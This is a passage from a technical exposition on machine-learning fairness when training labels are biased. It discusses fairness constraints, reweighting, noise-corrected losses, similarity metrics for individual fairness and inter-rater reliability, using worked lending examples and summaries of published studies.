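"Qualified" here means having a positive label in the original data. The results follow the theory with one exception. Flipping the labels of unqualified over-30s should have broken the constraint on true positive rates in the credit data, but it hardly did. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that few over-30s were unqualified and that the true positive rates were already close to 100%, so they could not change much. They also acknowledge that the original labels may contain errors.

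### When the errors follow a feature

In case 1, the copying model has equal true positive rates on the observed labels but unequal ones on the true labels. Liao and Naghizadeh's result rules this out when reviewers miss good risks only in the disadvantaged group, as they did here, but it also assumes that reviewers miss the same share of qualified people at every score. In case 1, they missed every good risk in the district and none outside it.

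The 30 people in Q with positive labels all live outside the district, so they are not a random sample of Q's 50 creditworthy members. A true positive rate calculated from them contains no information about the 20 creditworthy members inside the district.

To see how much this matters, divide Q's creditworthy members into segments, such as districts. For segment s, let w be its share of those members, b the share who keep their label and T the share whom the model accepts. Then

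real true positive rate = Σ wₛTₛ

observed true positive rate = Σ wₛbₛTₛ / Σ wₛbₛ

If b is the same in every segment, it cancels out and the two rates are equal. In case 1, the district has weight 0.4 and the rest of Q has weight 0.6. For the copying model, b and T are both 0 in the district and 1 elsewhere, so the real rate is 0.6 and the observed rate is 1.

A few correct labels in the district would reveal only part of the gap. Suppose the reviewers had approved five of its 20 creditworthy applicants, and the model still refused everyone who lived there. The model would accept 30 of the 35 people in Q with positive labels, or 86%. The auditor would measure a gap of 14 points between P and Q, when the real gap was 40.

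The same 20 errors would have done far less harm if they had been random. Suppose the files are detailed enough to distinguish creditworthy applicants from the rest. With random errors, 60% of Q's creditworthy applicants would have a positive label, whatever their files contain. A model that accepts anyone more likely than not to have a positive label would accept all of them and be right about everyone. With the actual errors, no creditworthy applicant in the district has a positive label, so the model learns to refuse them.

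### Using a constraint to undo the errors

If more than half of Q's creditworthy applicants are mislabeled at random, a model trained for accuracy alone will refuse them all. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an equal opportunity constraint can prevent this, even though the lender applies it to the incorrect labels.

Suppose the reviewers wrongly rejected 30 of Q's 50 creditworthy applicants at random and made no mistakes in P. The files again contain enough information to tell creditworthy applicants from the others. Since 60% of Q's creditworthy applicants now have a negative label, the model that best fits the labels accepts the 50 creditworthy applicants in P and nobody in Q. Its decisions differ from only 20 labels, while the correct model's decisions differ from 30.

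With the constraint, the lender can refuse all of Q's good risks only if it also refuses all of P's. That would mean disagreeing with 50 more labels, or 70 in total, so the correct model becomes the best choice. The constraint works because P's labels are accurate, and there are enough of them that refusing Q's good risks means disagreeing with more labels than approving them does. In this example, it would work even if the reviewers had rejected 49 of Q's 50 good risks.

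Real files do not separate good risks from bad ones perfectly. Let r be Q's share of all applicants, η the share of people whom even the best possible model gets wrong, and ν the share of Q's positive labels that reviewers flip. If flipped labels are the only problem with the data, the constraint recovers the best model when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[ (1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η ] > 0

If Q makes up half of the applicants and η is 20%, the method works as long as the reviewers flip less than 75% of Q's positive labels. If Q makes up a quarter or less of the applicants and η is below a third, the method works unless the reviewers flip all of them.

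Blum and Stangl's proof requires that the best model accept the same share of each group and have the same error rate in each, so the groups have equal base rates. It also requires that the flips be unrelated to anything in the files. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the inequality is necessary and sufficient in this setting, and they extend the result to cases that vary in how hard they are to predict.

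Equalized odds would not have helped the lender. The correct model accepts 30 people in Q whose labels are wrongly negative, so its observed false positive rate is 30/80 in Q and zero in P. The constraint would therefore rule out the correct model.

Demographic parity has a different weakness, which appears when people are missing from the data instead of mislabelled. In an example from Blum and Stangl, half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified members of the disadvantaged group are missing from the dataset. On this data, the correct model accepts a third of the disadvantaged group and half of the other group, so it fails demographic parity, although it would pass on the full population.

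Requiring equal opportunity does not change the lender's choice of model in case 1, because the copying model already agrees with every label and so has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups.

### Changing the weights

Lenders can also leave the model unconstrained and give some labels more weight in training. Blum and Stangl describe a simple version that multiplies the weight of Q's positive labels until positives are as common in Q as in P. With 20 positive and 80 negative labels in Q, and 50 of each in P, the multiplier is 4. The labels of Q's creditworthy applicants then have a total weight of 80 for acceptance and 30 for refusal, so the model accepts those applicants.

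This repair fails if two faults in the data cancel out in the share of positive labels. Suppose a quarter of Q is qualified, reviewers flip half of the positive labels to negative, and two thirds of the unqualified members are missing from the data. Of every 24 people in Q, six are qualified, and three of them keep their positive labels. The other 18 are unqualified, and six of them remain in the data. The dataset then has three positive labels among 12 people, which is the correct share of a quarter. The lender sees nothing to adjust, although half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

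Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a more general method. They point out that changing labels may be legally risky, because someone could accuse the institution of training its model on falsified data, so they change only the weights of the training examples. The program trains a model and checks its acceptance rate in each group. If a group's rate is too low, the program gives that group's positive labels more weight and its negative labels less, then retrains the model. It repeats this until the rates meet the chosen fairness definition.

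The method rests on an assumption about how annotators go wrong. Jiang and Nachum suppose that the true labels satisfy the fairness definition, and that the annotators stay as close to them as they can while still showing a certain amount of bias. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the definition is demographic parity, the assumption implies that

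true odds of a positive label = observed odds × a constant for the group

Under this assumption, training on the weighted data is provably equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people.

Random flips violate this assumption. If reviewers miss 60% of good risks at random, applicants with a 50% chance of repaying have positive labels 20% of the time, and correcting their odds requires multiplying by 4. Applicants with a 90% chance have positive labels 36% of the time, and correcting their odds requires multiplying by 16, so no single constant works for both. Blum and Stangl raise this as a general concern about reweighting, because each formula assumes one model of how the errors arose.

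In case 1 the observed odds in the district are zero and remain zero when multiplied by any constant, so extra weight on Q's positive labels can only affect decisions about people outside the district. If the files from outside the district leave some doubt about who will repay, the lender could close the gap between P and Q by accepting more of the doubtful applicants, without helping any of the 20 people whom the reviewers wronged.

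### When a constraint makes things worse

Wang and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints on wrong labels can do real harm. They allow errors in both directions, at rates that differ between groups. They also assume that the model knows nothing about the truth beyond what the observed labels contain. In other words, among people with the same observed label, it accepts good and bad risks equally often. It follows that

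real true positive rate = (1 − ε⁺) × observed true positive rate + ε⁺ × observed false positive rate

where ε⁺ is again the share of a group's positives with a negative label. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the observed labels, its real true positive rates then differ between P and Q by

| observed true positive rate − observed false positive rate | × | ε⁺(P) − ε⁺(Q) |

The copying model in case 1 fits the assumption exactly. Its observed rates are 1 and 0, and the reviewers missed none of P's good risks and 40% of Q's, so the formula gives a gap of 0.4, which is the real difference between 100% and 60%. The formula also implies that the gap grows as the model predicts the biased labels more accurately.

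But the assumption fails for a model that has learned something true that the labels leave out. In the earlier example with random errors, the observed rates in Q were 80% and 37%, and the formula gives a true positive rate of 63%, although the actual rate was 80%. The derivation that gave 80% assumes that the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, while Wang and colleagues' formula assumes that the model has learned them. An auditor who has only the observed labels cannot tell which assumption holds.

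A constraint can also damage decisions about the group whose labels are correct. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model handles four kinds of file and must apply the same rule to both groups. All of group A's labels are right, but within each kind of file, a quarter of group B's labels are wrong.

| Kind of file | Group A | Group B | Decision under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 people, all truly negative | 300 people, all truly negative | Reject |
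| 2 | 100 people, all truly negative | 100 people, all truly positive | Accept |
| 3 | 100 people, all truly positive | 100 people, all truly positive | Reject |
| 4 | 100 people, all truly positive | 100 people, all truly positive | Accept |

Without the constraint, the best rule accepts kinds 3 and 4 and is right about everyone in A. Its observed true positive rate is 100% in A but 50% in B, so it violates equal opportunity. The constrained rule has an observed rate of 50% in both groups. Its real rate is 50% in A and 67% in B, and it is wrong about half of A. Group B gains nothing, because its real true positive rate was already 67% without the constraint.

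Wang and colleagues prove a starker result for two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with random errors in both directions. A single rule applied to both groups has a true positive rate of T and a false positive rate of F in the correctly labeled group. In the other group, some people labeled positive are truly negative, so the observed true positive rate is a weighted average of T and F. The two groups' observed true positive rates can be equal only if T equals F, which means the model accepts truly negative people as often as truly positive ones.

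Blum and Stangl could reach the opposite conclusion because reviewers in their setting never give an undeserved positive label, so the observed true positive rate is not diluted in this way. Their setting also lets the model use different rules for different groups.

Wang and colleagues found similar damage in the income data after flipping 30% of women's labels at random. Requiring equal true positive rates narrowed the gap between women and men from about 5 points to 2. But the false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. Accuracy fell by 3 points for women and by 7 points for men, even though the men's labels were unchanged.

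Their remedy is to build the error rates into the training. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty for a prediction if the true label is positive, and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is negative. For a person with a positive observed label, the program uses

[ (1 − ε⁻)ℓ₁ − ε⁺ℓ₀ ] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

and it uses a matching formula for negative labels. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of Q's good risks at random and never approve a bad one. The penalty is then (ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀)/0.6 for a positive label and ℓ₀ for a negative one. A creditworthy person has a 60% chance of the positive label and a 40% chance of the negative one, so the penalty averages out to ℓ₁, as it should. The program corrects the fairness constraint in the same way.

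To use this correction, the lender must know or estimate each group's error rates, and the rates must apply evenly within the group. They do not in case 1, where everyone in the district has a negative label, so the corrected penalty there is still ℓ₀ and the model still learns to refuse them.

### Measurements on damaged labels

All of these results concern stylised errors. Ceccon and colleagues measured how large the effects are with ordinary data and models in their comparison of wrong labels with missing people, which used undamaged test labels and no fairness constraint. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups for four of their tests.

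| Data and disadvantaged group | No change | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In the income data, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels did as much harm as training with no women at all. The effect was small in the employment data, where the other features reveal little about race. To learn an error that affects only one group, a model has to be able to distinguish that group from the others. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much the features reveal about group membership by training a second model to predict it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That model scored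 0.998 on the X-rays and 0.93 on the income data, but only 0.68 on the employment data.

They also report that leaving a group out of the training data can be better than including it with bad labels. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of eight tests. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that bad labels do harm.

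Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed if the test labels share it. This is only partly true for random flips like theirs. As long as some positive labels survive, they are a random sample of the original positives, so an auditor could still use them to find roughly the right gap in true positive rates. The warning fully applies to errors that depend on a feature, as in case 1. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, a study of methods for correcting labels, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) test each model on both the damaged labels and the original ones.

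Parikh and colleagues did the same with images and found a case in which the observed gap shrank while the real one grew. They used 30,000 photographs of faces, each with an outline marking part of the image. They left the men's outlines alone, shrank some of the women's, and trained a model to draw the outlines. They scored each drawn outline by dividing the area it shares with the labelled outline by the total area that either covers. The table gives the difference between men's and women's average scores.

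| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on the damaged outlines | Gap measured on the true outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 17.0% |

An auditor with only the damaged outlines would have concluded that the model had become slightly fairer. When half of the outlines were shrunk, the model probably still drew most women's outlines at close to full size, so its results didn't match many of the damaged labels and it looked worse than it was. When three quarters were shrunk, it had probably learned to draw women's outlines too small, so its results matched the labels better even though they fit the faces less well.

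The observed gap can also be much larger than the true gap. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the gap was 8.28 points on the damaged outlines and 1.65 on the true ones.

They then trained models with penalties for unequal treatment of the two groups. One penalty, based on demographic parity, compared how much of the image the model marked for men and for women. The other, based on equalized odds, compared error rates measured against the damaged outlines. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the real gap was 5.5 points without a penalty and between 5.6 and 5.8 with one or both penalties. The penalties worked better on photographs of skin lesions, where they reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14, but the model's average score also fell by about two points.

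## Where the similarity measure comes from

The individual fairness condition contains no labels, but someone has to build the similarity measure it relies on. In case 1, the test result depends on whether that measure takes account of where people live.

### Case 1 with and without the district

Suppose the 100 creditworthy applicants again fall into 20 sets of five, and the files in each set are nearly identical apart from the addresses. Each set contains one wrongly labelled applicant from the district and four correctly labelled applicants from elsewhere. The other 100 applicants resemble only one another. An auditor compares each applicant's label with those of the four nearest neighbours.

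If the similarity measure ignores the district, a wronged applicant's neighbours are the other members of the set, who all have positive labels. If it gives the district a lot of weight, the neighbours are other people from the district, who all have negative labels.

| | District ignored | District counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for each of the 20 wronged applicants | 1 | 0 |
| Gap for each of the other 80 creditworthy applicants | 0.25 | 0 |
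| Gap for everyone else | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency score | 0.80 | 1 |

The individual fairness test flags all 20 wronged applicants if the similarity measure ignores district, and a program like iFlipper would then correct every one of their labels. The test flags no labels if the measure includes district.

A similarity measure can also give the district a small weight. Suppose two applicants have otherwise identical files, but only one lives in the district, and the measure places them 0.3 apart. Individual fairness then allows a model to give the resident a chance of a loan up to 30 percentage points lower than the other applicant's.

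Whether to count the district is partly a question of fact. Its residents are as creditworthy as anyone else, but the lender doesn't know that. A lender who trusts the data will count the district, and one who assumes that the groups are alike will not. Even if residents did default more often, perhaps because a large employer had closed, someone would have to decide whether to hold that against each of them. That is a moral judgement, which more repayment data would not settle.

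### Raw features

The simplest measure, used in situation testing, compares the files as recorded. This works in case 1 if the auditor leaves out the address and the rest of the file is accurate. But institutions also produce many of the features in a file, and can make the same kinds of mistakes in them as in the labels.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from criminal records. In 1978 California's Supreme Court allowed juvenile courts to rely on an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony, which the state's adult courts could not do. Two people who had done the same thing, one just under 18 and one just over, could therefore end up with different records, and a similarity measure based on past convictions would then treat them as different.

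Adding features does not necessarily help. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, considers files so detailed that no two people have the same one, for instance because they include fingerprints or photographs of faces. If the measure places any two people with different files at distance 1, every model satisfies individual fairness. If it places everyone at distance 0, a model must treat everyone the same to satisfy the definition. Between these extremes, the choice of features and weights determines what the definition forbids.

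### Distances learned from the labels

A lender could use a program to learn the weights instead of choosing them by hand. A common approach is to find weights that place people with the same label close together and people with different labels far apart. In case 1, the members of each set differ only in their addresses, and the one with the negative label always lives in the district. The program would therefore give the district a large weight, and an auditor who used the resulting measure would find no violation.

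Räz describes a version of individual fairness that measures how similar people are by their true labels instead of their features. Two people with the same probability of a positive true label must get the same prediction. This requirement is sensible with true labels, but it is weak when people's files are detailed, because few people then share exactly the same probability.

Measuring similarity by observed labels gives the wrong result in case 1. Everyone in the district has zero probability of a positive label, so a model must treat all 40 residents alike to pass. The model that copies the reviewers passes, while the model that correctly accepts 20 residents and refuses the other 20 fails.

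Dwork and colleagues suggest using machine learning to learn distances within the general population, then having people with knowledge of both groups match each member of the minority with someone in that population. In case 1, the lender could learn reliable distances from group P, whose labels are correct. But nobody in P lives in the district, so the lender cannot learn from P's data whether living there matters, and the people who do the matching would have to decide.

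### A fair-minded arbiter

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) describes how to build a measure from such decisions. The method relies on an arbiter, a person who knows the field, answers honestly and has no explicit biases. The arbiter has to recognise when two people are similar but doesn't have to explain why.

Ilvento uses two kinds of question. The easy kind asks whether person a is more like b or more like c. The hard kind asks for the distance between two people as a number, which few people are used to giving. The method asks mostly easy questions:

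1. Choose one applicant as a reference point, r.
2. Sort everyone else by their distance from r, using only easy questions.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two distances are nearly equal, give everyone between them the same distance. Otherwise, split the list in half and repeat.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as | d(r, x) − d(r, y) |.

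Sorting 200 applicants takes roughly 1,250 easy questions, whereas asking about every pair would take 19,900 hard ones. If x is 0.3 from the reference point r and y is 0.5 from r, the estimated distance between x and y is 0.2. The true distance is at least that large. Underestimating a distance is safe because it makes the fairness condition stricter. But underestimates can make the condition so strict that the model has to treat nearly everyone alike, so Ilvento repeats the procedure with several reference points and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

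Ilvento proves that the method works but does not test it on people. The main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, whose answers are consistent and do not change. A second version allows small errors in the numerical answers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only the easy questions and allow wrong answers. They assume that an expert who compares person i with j and k will call k the closer one with probability

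exp(d²(i, j)) / [ exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k)) ]

If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly picks k about 73% of the time, and if they are 4 and 1, about 95% of the time. The program searches for the feature weights that best explain all the answers. Olson and colleagues prove that its estimate approaches the true measure as the amount of data grows.

This proof requires the errors to scatter around the truth. Fleisher argues that human judgements of similarity may be systematically biased, in which case asking more people will not remove the bias. If the reviewers in case 1 served as the experts, and all thought that people from the district were different, the program would converge on a measure that takes the district into account.

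Ilvento proposes a check for implicit bias. The interviewer asks the arbiter whether a sensitive feature should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same people with that feature removed or changed, and a different answer suggests that the feature influenced the original judgment. This could expose reviewers who wrongly believed they were ignoring the district. It would not help with reviewers who said the district should count, or with a feature nobody had thought to ask about.

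### Measures learned from people's judgements

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, tried to learn a similarity measure from people's judgements. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed checks for attention and speed. Each participant read short descriptions of the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida, rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail.

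The researchers inferred similarity from the ratings, counting two defendants with the same rating as similar, and didn't ask anyone to judge who resembled whom. They trained three programs on 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this ten times with different splits. The similarity measures the programs learned were only slightly better than plain distance between the files at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the five nearest neighbours. They were clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had the rating closer to a third defendant's.

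The researchers also trained one of the programs on COMPAS's own scores. It got 29% to 38% of comparisons wrong, depending on how far apart the scores had to be, while plain distance got 31% to 40% wrong. The difference was at most five percentage points, about the same size as the variation between runs, though the researchers call it a large margin.

A more basic problem with using these ratings to check labels is that participants judged risk, not fairness, and earned a ten-cent bonus for each bail decision that matched the defendant's record of reoffending. This rewarded them for agreeing with the observed labels, including any that reflected uneven policing. Their ratings also did not determine their bail decisions. Among defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

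Twenty people is also a small sample. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) cites an average of 224 participants for online experiments at a leading human-computer interaction conference.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked ten annotators directly whether a risk assessment system should treat two defendants similarly. They judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, using cards that left out race. Their agreement was 0.55 for black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah then fitted a separate similarity measure for each population to the majority's answers.

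Another 60 people judged how large a difference in risk scores between similar defendants was acceptable. The median limit was 0.039 among 30 black respondents and 0.063 among 30 white respondents, but the evidence was too weak to show that the two populations differ. Each group judged only defendants of its own race, so a difference could have come from the defendants as well as the respondents.

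Because Shah's measures compare people only within a population, they allow a model to give everyone in one population a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. According to Shah, choosing a rule for comparing people across populations is a further normative choice. The lender in case 1 needs such a rule, because no comparison within the district can reveal the error.

### Asking which features should count

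Nguyen and colleagues tested whether age, sex and race belong in the comparison. They reasoned that if a similarity measure is good, people should find it unfair when two defendants it rates as similar get opposite predictions, so every answer of "fair" counts against the measure.

One study used 14 pairs of defendants with similar criminal histories, drawn from Maryland court records. In each pair, a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. The researchers randomly divided 234 participants into four groups. One group saw only the criminal histories, and each of the others also saw the defendants' race, age group or sex.

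| Features shown | Share of answers that called the difference fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The first row is more striking because people who saw only the criminal histories accepted the opposite predictions more than half the time. Even the basic measure therefore did badly by the experiment's own standard. Some participants may have thought that one more conviction made the pairs different enough to justify different predictions.

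Participants could also explain their answers. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, participants called the difference unfair and said that race should not matter or did not affect their answer. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, participants used it to justify the different predictions, often arguing that younger people are less mature or have more years left to offend.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure for these tools should include age and sex but ignore race. The votes do not support this distinction, since neither adding race nor adding sex made a significant difference. The researchers base it instead on law and moral argument. American courts examine distinctions by race most strictly, followed by sex and then age. The researchers also argue that any link between race and violence reflects historical disadvantage, and that almost everyone would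 object if two defendants who differed only in race got opposite predictions. A measure that counted race might rate those two defendants as different enough to permit the opposite predictions.

These arguments are reasonable, but they are the kind of judgement that the experiment was supposed to supply. For the lender, a survey could show whether people think the district should count, but not whether they are right.

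### Whether similar treatment is enough

Fleisher's example of a college that rejects every applicant gives one reason to doubt that individual fairness can define fairness. Fleisher also describes a risk assessment tool whose makers raise every defendant's score by the same amount for no reason. The differences between scores do not change, so the tool still satisfies the condition, but every defendant has grounds for complaint.

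Dwork and colleagues partly answer this by looking for the fair model with the smallest loss, since a lender that refuses everyone earns nothing. Räz likewise notes that rejecting everyone is costly and need not discriminate against any group. But neither point protects the district in case 1. If the similarity measure takes the district into account, refusing everyone there treats similar people alike. It also appears to cost the lender nothing, because every applicant there is labeled a bad risk.

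Fleisher's other main objection is that individual fairness presupposes the moral judgements it was meant to supply. One university in Fleisher's examples favours white applicants because racism on campus makes it harder for black students to succeed. Another adds points to black applicants' test scores because those students have had less access to test preparation. Each university can find a similarity measure under which its policy is individually fair. One already has to know which use of race is fair to say that only the second university's measure is acceptable.

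Case 1 supports this objection. Both versions of the measure in the first table are mathematically valid, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the one that finds the wronged applicants. One reply is that the measure is still useful for applying moral judgements consistently once people have made them. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but accepting it means giving up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness.

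The reply also requires that the judgements fit on a single scale, and Fleisher doubts that they always do. A college may be unable to say whether a gifted musician or a gifted mathematician has the stronger application, and giving one of them a slightly better exam score would not settle the question. If such qualities have no common scale, the distance between the two applicants may have no correct value. This is less of a problem for a lender that cares only about repayment.

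### Rearranging the scores

Individual fairness can be abused even when the similarity measure is sound. Räz proves that someone can take a model that satisfies individual fairness and change its scores to a group's disadvantage without violating the condition. The condition permits this because it allows any change that never widens a gap between two scores.

One such change flattens a range of scores. Everyone in the range gets the lowest score in it, and everyone above moves down by the width of the range. Another change, which Räz calls folding, reverses the order within the range. For a range from t to t′, the new score is

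- x, if the old score x is below t
- 2t − x, if x is between t and t′
- x − 2(t′ − t), if x is above t′

With a range from 0.5 to 0.6, the two changes have these effects:

| Original score | After flattening | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Five members of P have a score of 0.5, five members of Q have 0.6, and five more people in each group have 0.9. The lender accepts all 20. After folding, the five members of Q who had 0.6 have 0.4 and lose their loans, while the five members of P who had scored lower keep theirs. No two people's scores are further apart than before.

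These manipulations work only if the groups' scores are distributed differently, so that one group is concentrated in the range. They can also hurt members of other groups with similar scores. They need not be deliberate. Räz points out that a developer might flatten scores simply by sorting people into risk bands.

In one experiment, Shah made a model look fairer by moving every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5. The share of similar pairs whose scores were too far apart fell from 22% to zero, but every score stayed on the same side of the 0.5 threshold, so no decision changed.

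An auditor can catch the folded model by comparing the groups' acceptance rates. P's is still 100%, while Q's has fallen to 50%. Räz concludes that individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity.

### A judgement in the open

Defenders of individual fairness can accept that the measure contains moral judgements but argue that it at least makes them visible. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to continual revision. They expect that usually a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Lenders and colleges already use measures of a kind, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, but often don't publish them.

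This is an advantage in case 1, because a lender that had to publish its measure would have to state whether the district counted. Residents could then object without seeing any labels or proving that a reviewer had made a mistake. Räz (2022), in an earlier version of the same paper, agrees that making such choices explicit has merit, but sees no clear reason why distances between people are the right way to express them.

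Publishing the measure helps less when the judgement is hidden inside a feature. A measure might omit the district but include a "residential stability" score that is low for everyone who lives there. Measures learned from an arbiter are also harder to debate, because the arbiter does not have to give reasons. Methods that use no measure still rely on judgement. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* notes that they depend on an oracle, someone or something that can recognise unfair treatment.

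An auditor can examine the labels before settling the dispute. In case 1, the consistency score is 1 with the district included and 0.80 without it, and the difference comes entirely from comparisons with the 20 wronged applicants. The lender would then know which files to examine and which assumption made them look correct.

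## Whether annotators err as groups or as persons

Under any similarity measure, a person is similar to themselves. So if two reviewers read the same applicant's file and reach different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, and an auditor can see this without deciding whether the district should count towards similarity.

Räz (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability is Individual Fairness*, proves that inter-rater reliability is a special case of individual fairness. The proof concerns tools that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. A rater r interviews offender i, reads the case files and fills in a questionnaire with answers x_r(i), which a model f turns into a prediction. A second rater, s, may record different answers about the same person.

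Räz changes the Lipschitz condition in two ways. The distance d now compares people instead of files, and it takes only two values: 0 if i and j are the same person and 1 if they are not. The condition becomes

D( f(x_r(i)), f(x_s(j)) ) ≤ d(i, j)

Predictions are never more than 1 apart, so two different people cannot violate the condition. When both predictions are for the same person, the right-hand side is 0, so any difference between them violates it. Counting violations therefore means counting how often two raters' answers lead to different predictions for the same person, which is what inter-rater reliability measures. The argument also applies to labels if f returns the label each rater chose.

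If raters agree less often about one group than another, members of the first group therefore get less individual fairness. Räz also points out that agreement is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it, since two raters can agree on a wrong description of someone. Their agreement can even be perfect if they share a prejudice.

### A second reading of the 200 files

Cohen's kappa, one of the most common measures of reliability, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

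κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_c is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned their actual number of positive labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose the lender has new reviewers read all 200 files. In case 1, they repeat the error about the district. In cases 2 and 3, they are careful and get every label right.

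| Case | Files on which the two readings differ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 200 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 of 200 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 of 200 | 0.80 |

In case 2 the two readings agree on 90% of files. The first reading has 80 positive labels and the second has 100, so chance agreement is (80 × 100 + 120 × 100)/200² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The second reading reveals all 20 errors in cases 2 and 3. It reveals none in case 1, where the lender could take the perfect score as proof that its labels are sound.

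### Case 3: two reviewers with opposite prejudices

The second reading doesn't distinguish case 2, where one reviewer was careless with everyone, from case 3, where reviewer 1 wronged only members of P and reviewer 2 wronged only members of Q. The table shows how many of the creditworthy applicants each reviewer approved.

| | Group P | Group Q | Gap (P minus Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | −50 points |
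| Reviewer 2 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | +50 points |
| All other reviewers | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 |

An auditor who compares the groups sees only the bottom row. Comparing similar applicants does reveal disagreement. If the reviewers got their files at random, the consistency score is about 0.84, as in case 2. But the auditor would probably blame carelessness, because the wronged applicants come equally from both groups. The two 50-point gaps appear only when the auditor separates the labels by both reviewer and group.

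This resembles the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Here, however, one of the two attributes belongs to the reviewer, so an auditor who searched every combination of the applicants' attributes would still miss the problem.

The lender does not know who is creditworthy, so it would see a weaker signal. Suppose each reviewer also read 20 files from uncreditworthy applicants in each group and correctly rejected them all. Reviewer 1 then approved 10 of 40 applicants from P and 20 of 40 from Q, a gap of 25 percentage points. The ratio of the rates is 0.5 and z is about 2.3, so this reviewer's decisions would fail both parts of the employment test described earlier.

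A lender with 40 unprejudiced reviewers should expect about one of them to show a gap that large by chance. The gap also would not be evidence of prejudice if reviewer 1 worked at a branch where applicants from P really were worse risks, so the comparison is fair only if the lender assigned files at random.

Having both reviewers read the same files would remove the second problem. Suppose they both read the same 80, with 20 good risks and 20 bad ones from each group. They disagree about 10 members of P and 10 members of Q, and kappa is 0.5 in each group. Comparing reliability between groups, as Räz suggests, would therefore show no difference. The auditor also has to look at the direction of the disagreements. Räz (2024), in *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset*, describes a bias index that does this:

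bias index = (cases that only one rater marks positive − cases that only the other marks positive) / all cases

If we count reviewer 2's extra approvals first, the index is 10/40, or 0.25, in P, −0.25 in Q, and zero for the two groups combined.

### Men and women rating emotional speech

Few studies have compared annotators both as groups and as individuals. Chien and Lee (2024) did so in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, which studies programs that recognise emotion in speech. People learn to hear emotion differently, and the programs learn from their ratings. The groups are the men and women who rated the recordings, not the speakers.

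Chien and Lee used two collections of recordings. IEMOCAP contains conversations between pairs of actors, rated by two men and four women. BIIC-Podcast contains Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts, rated by 30 men and 59 women, with three to seven of them rating each recording. In both collections the final label is the emotion with the most votes. Chien and Lee kept the recordings labelled neutral, happy, angry or sad, and measured how often the voted label matched the men's consensus and how often it matched the women's.

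| | IEMOCAP, 6 raters | BIIC-Podcast, 89 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5,618 | 61,469 |
| Voted label matches the men | 80.7% | 63.6% |
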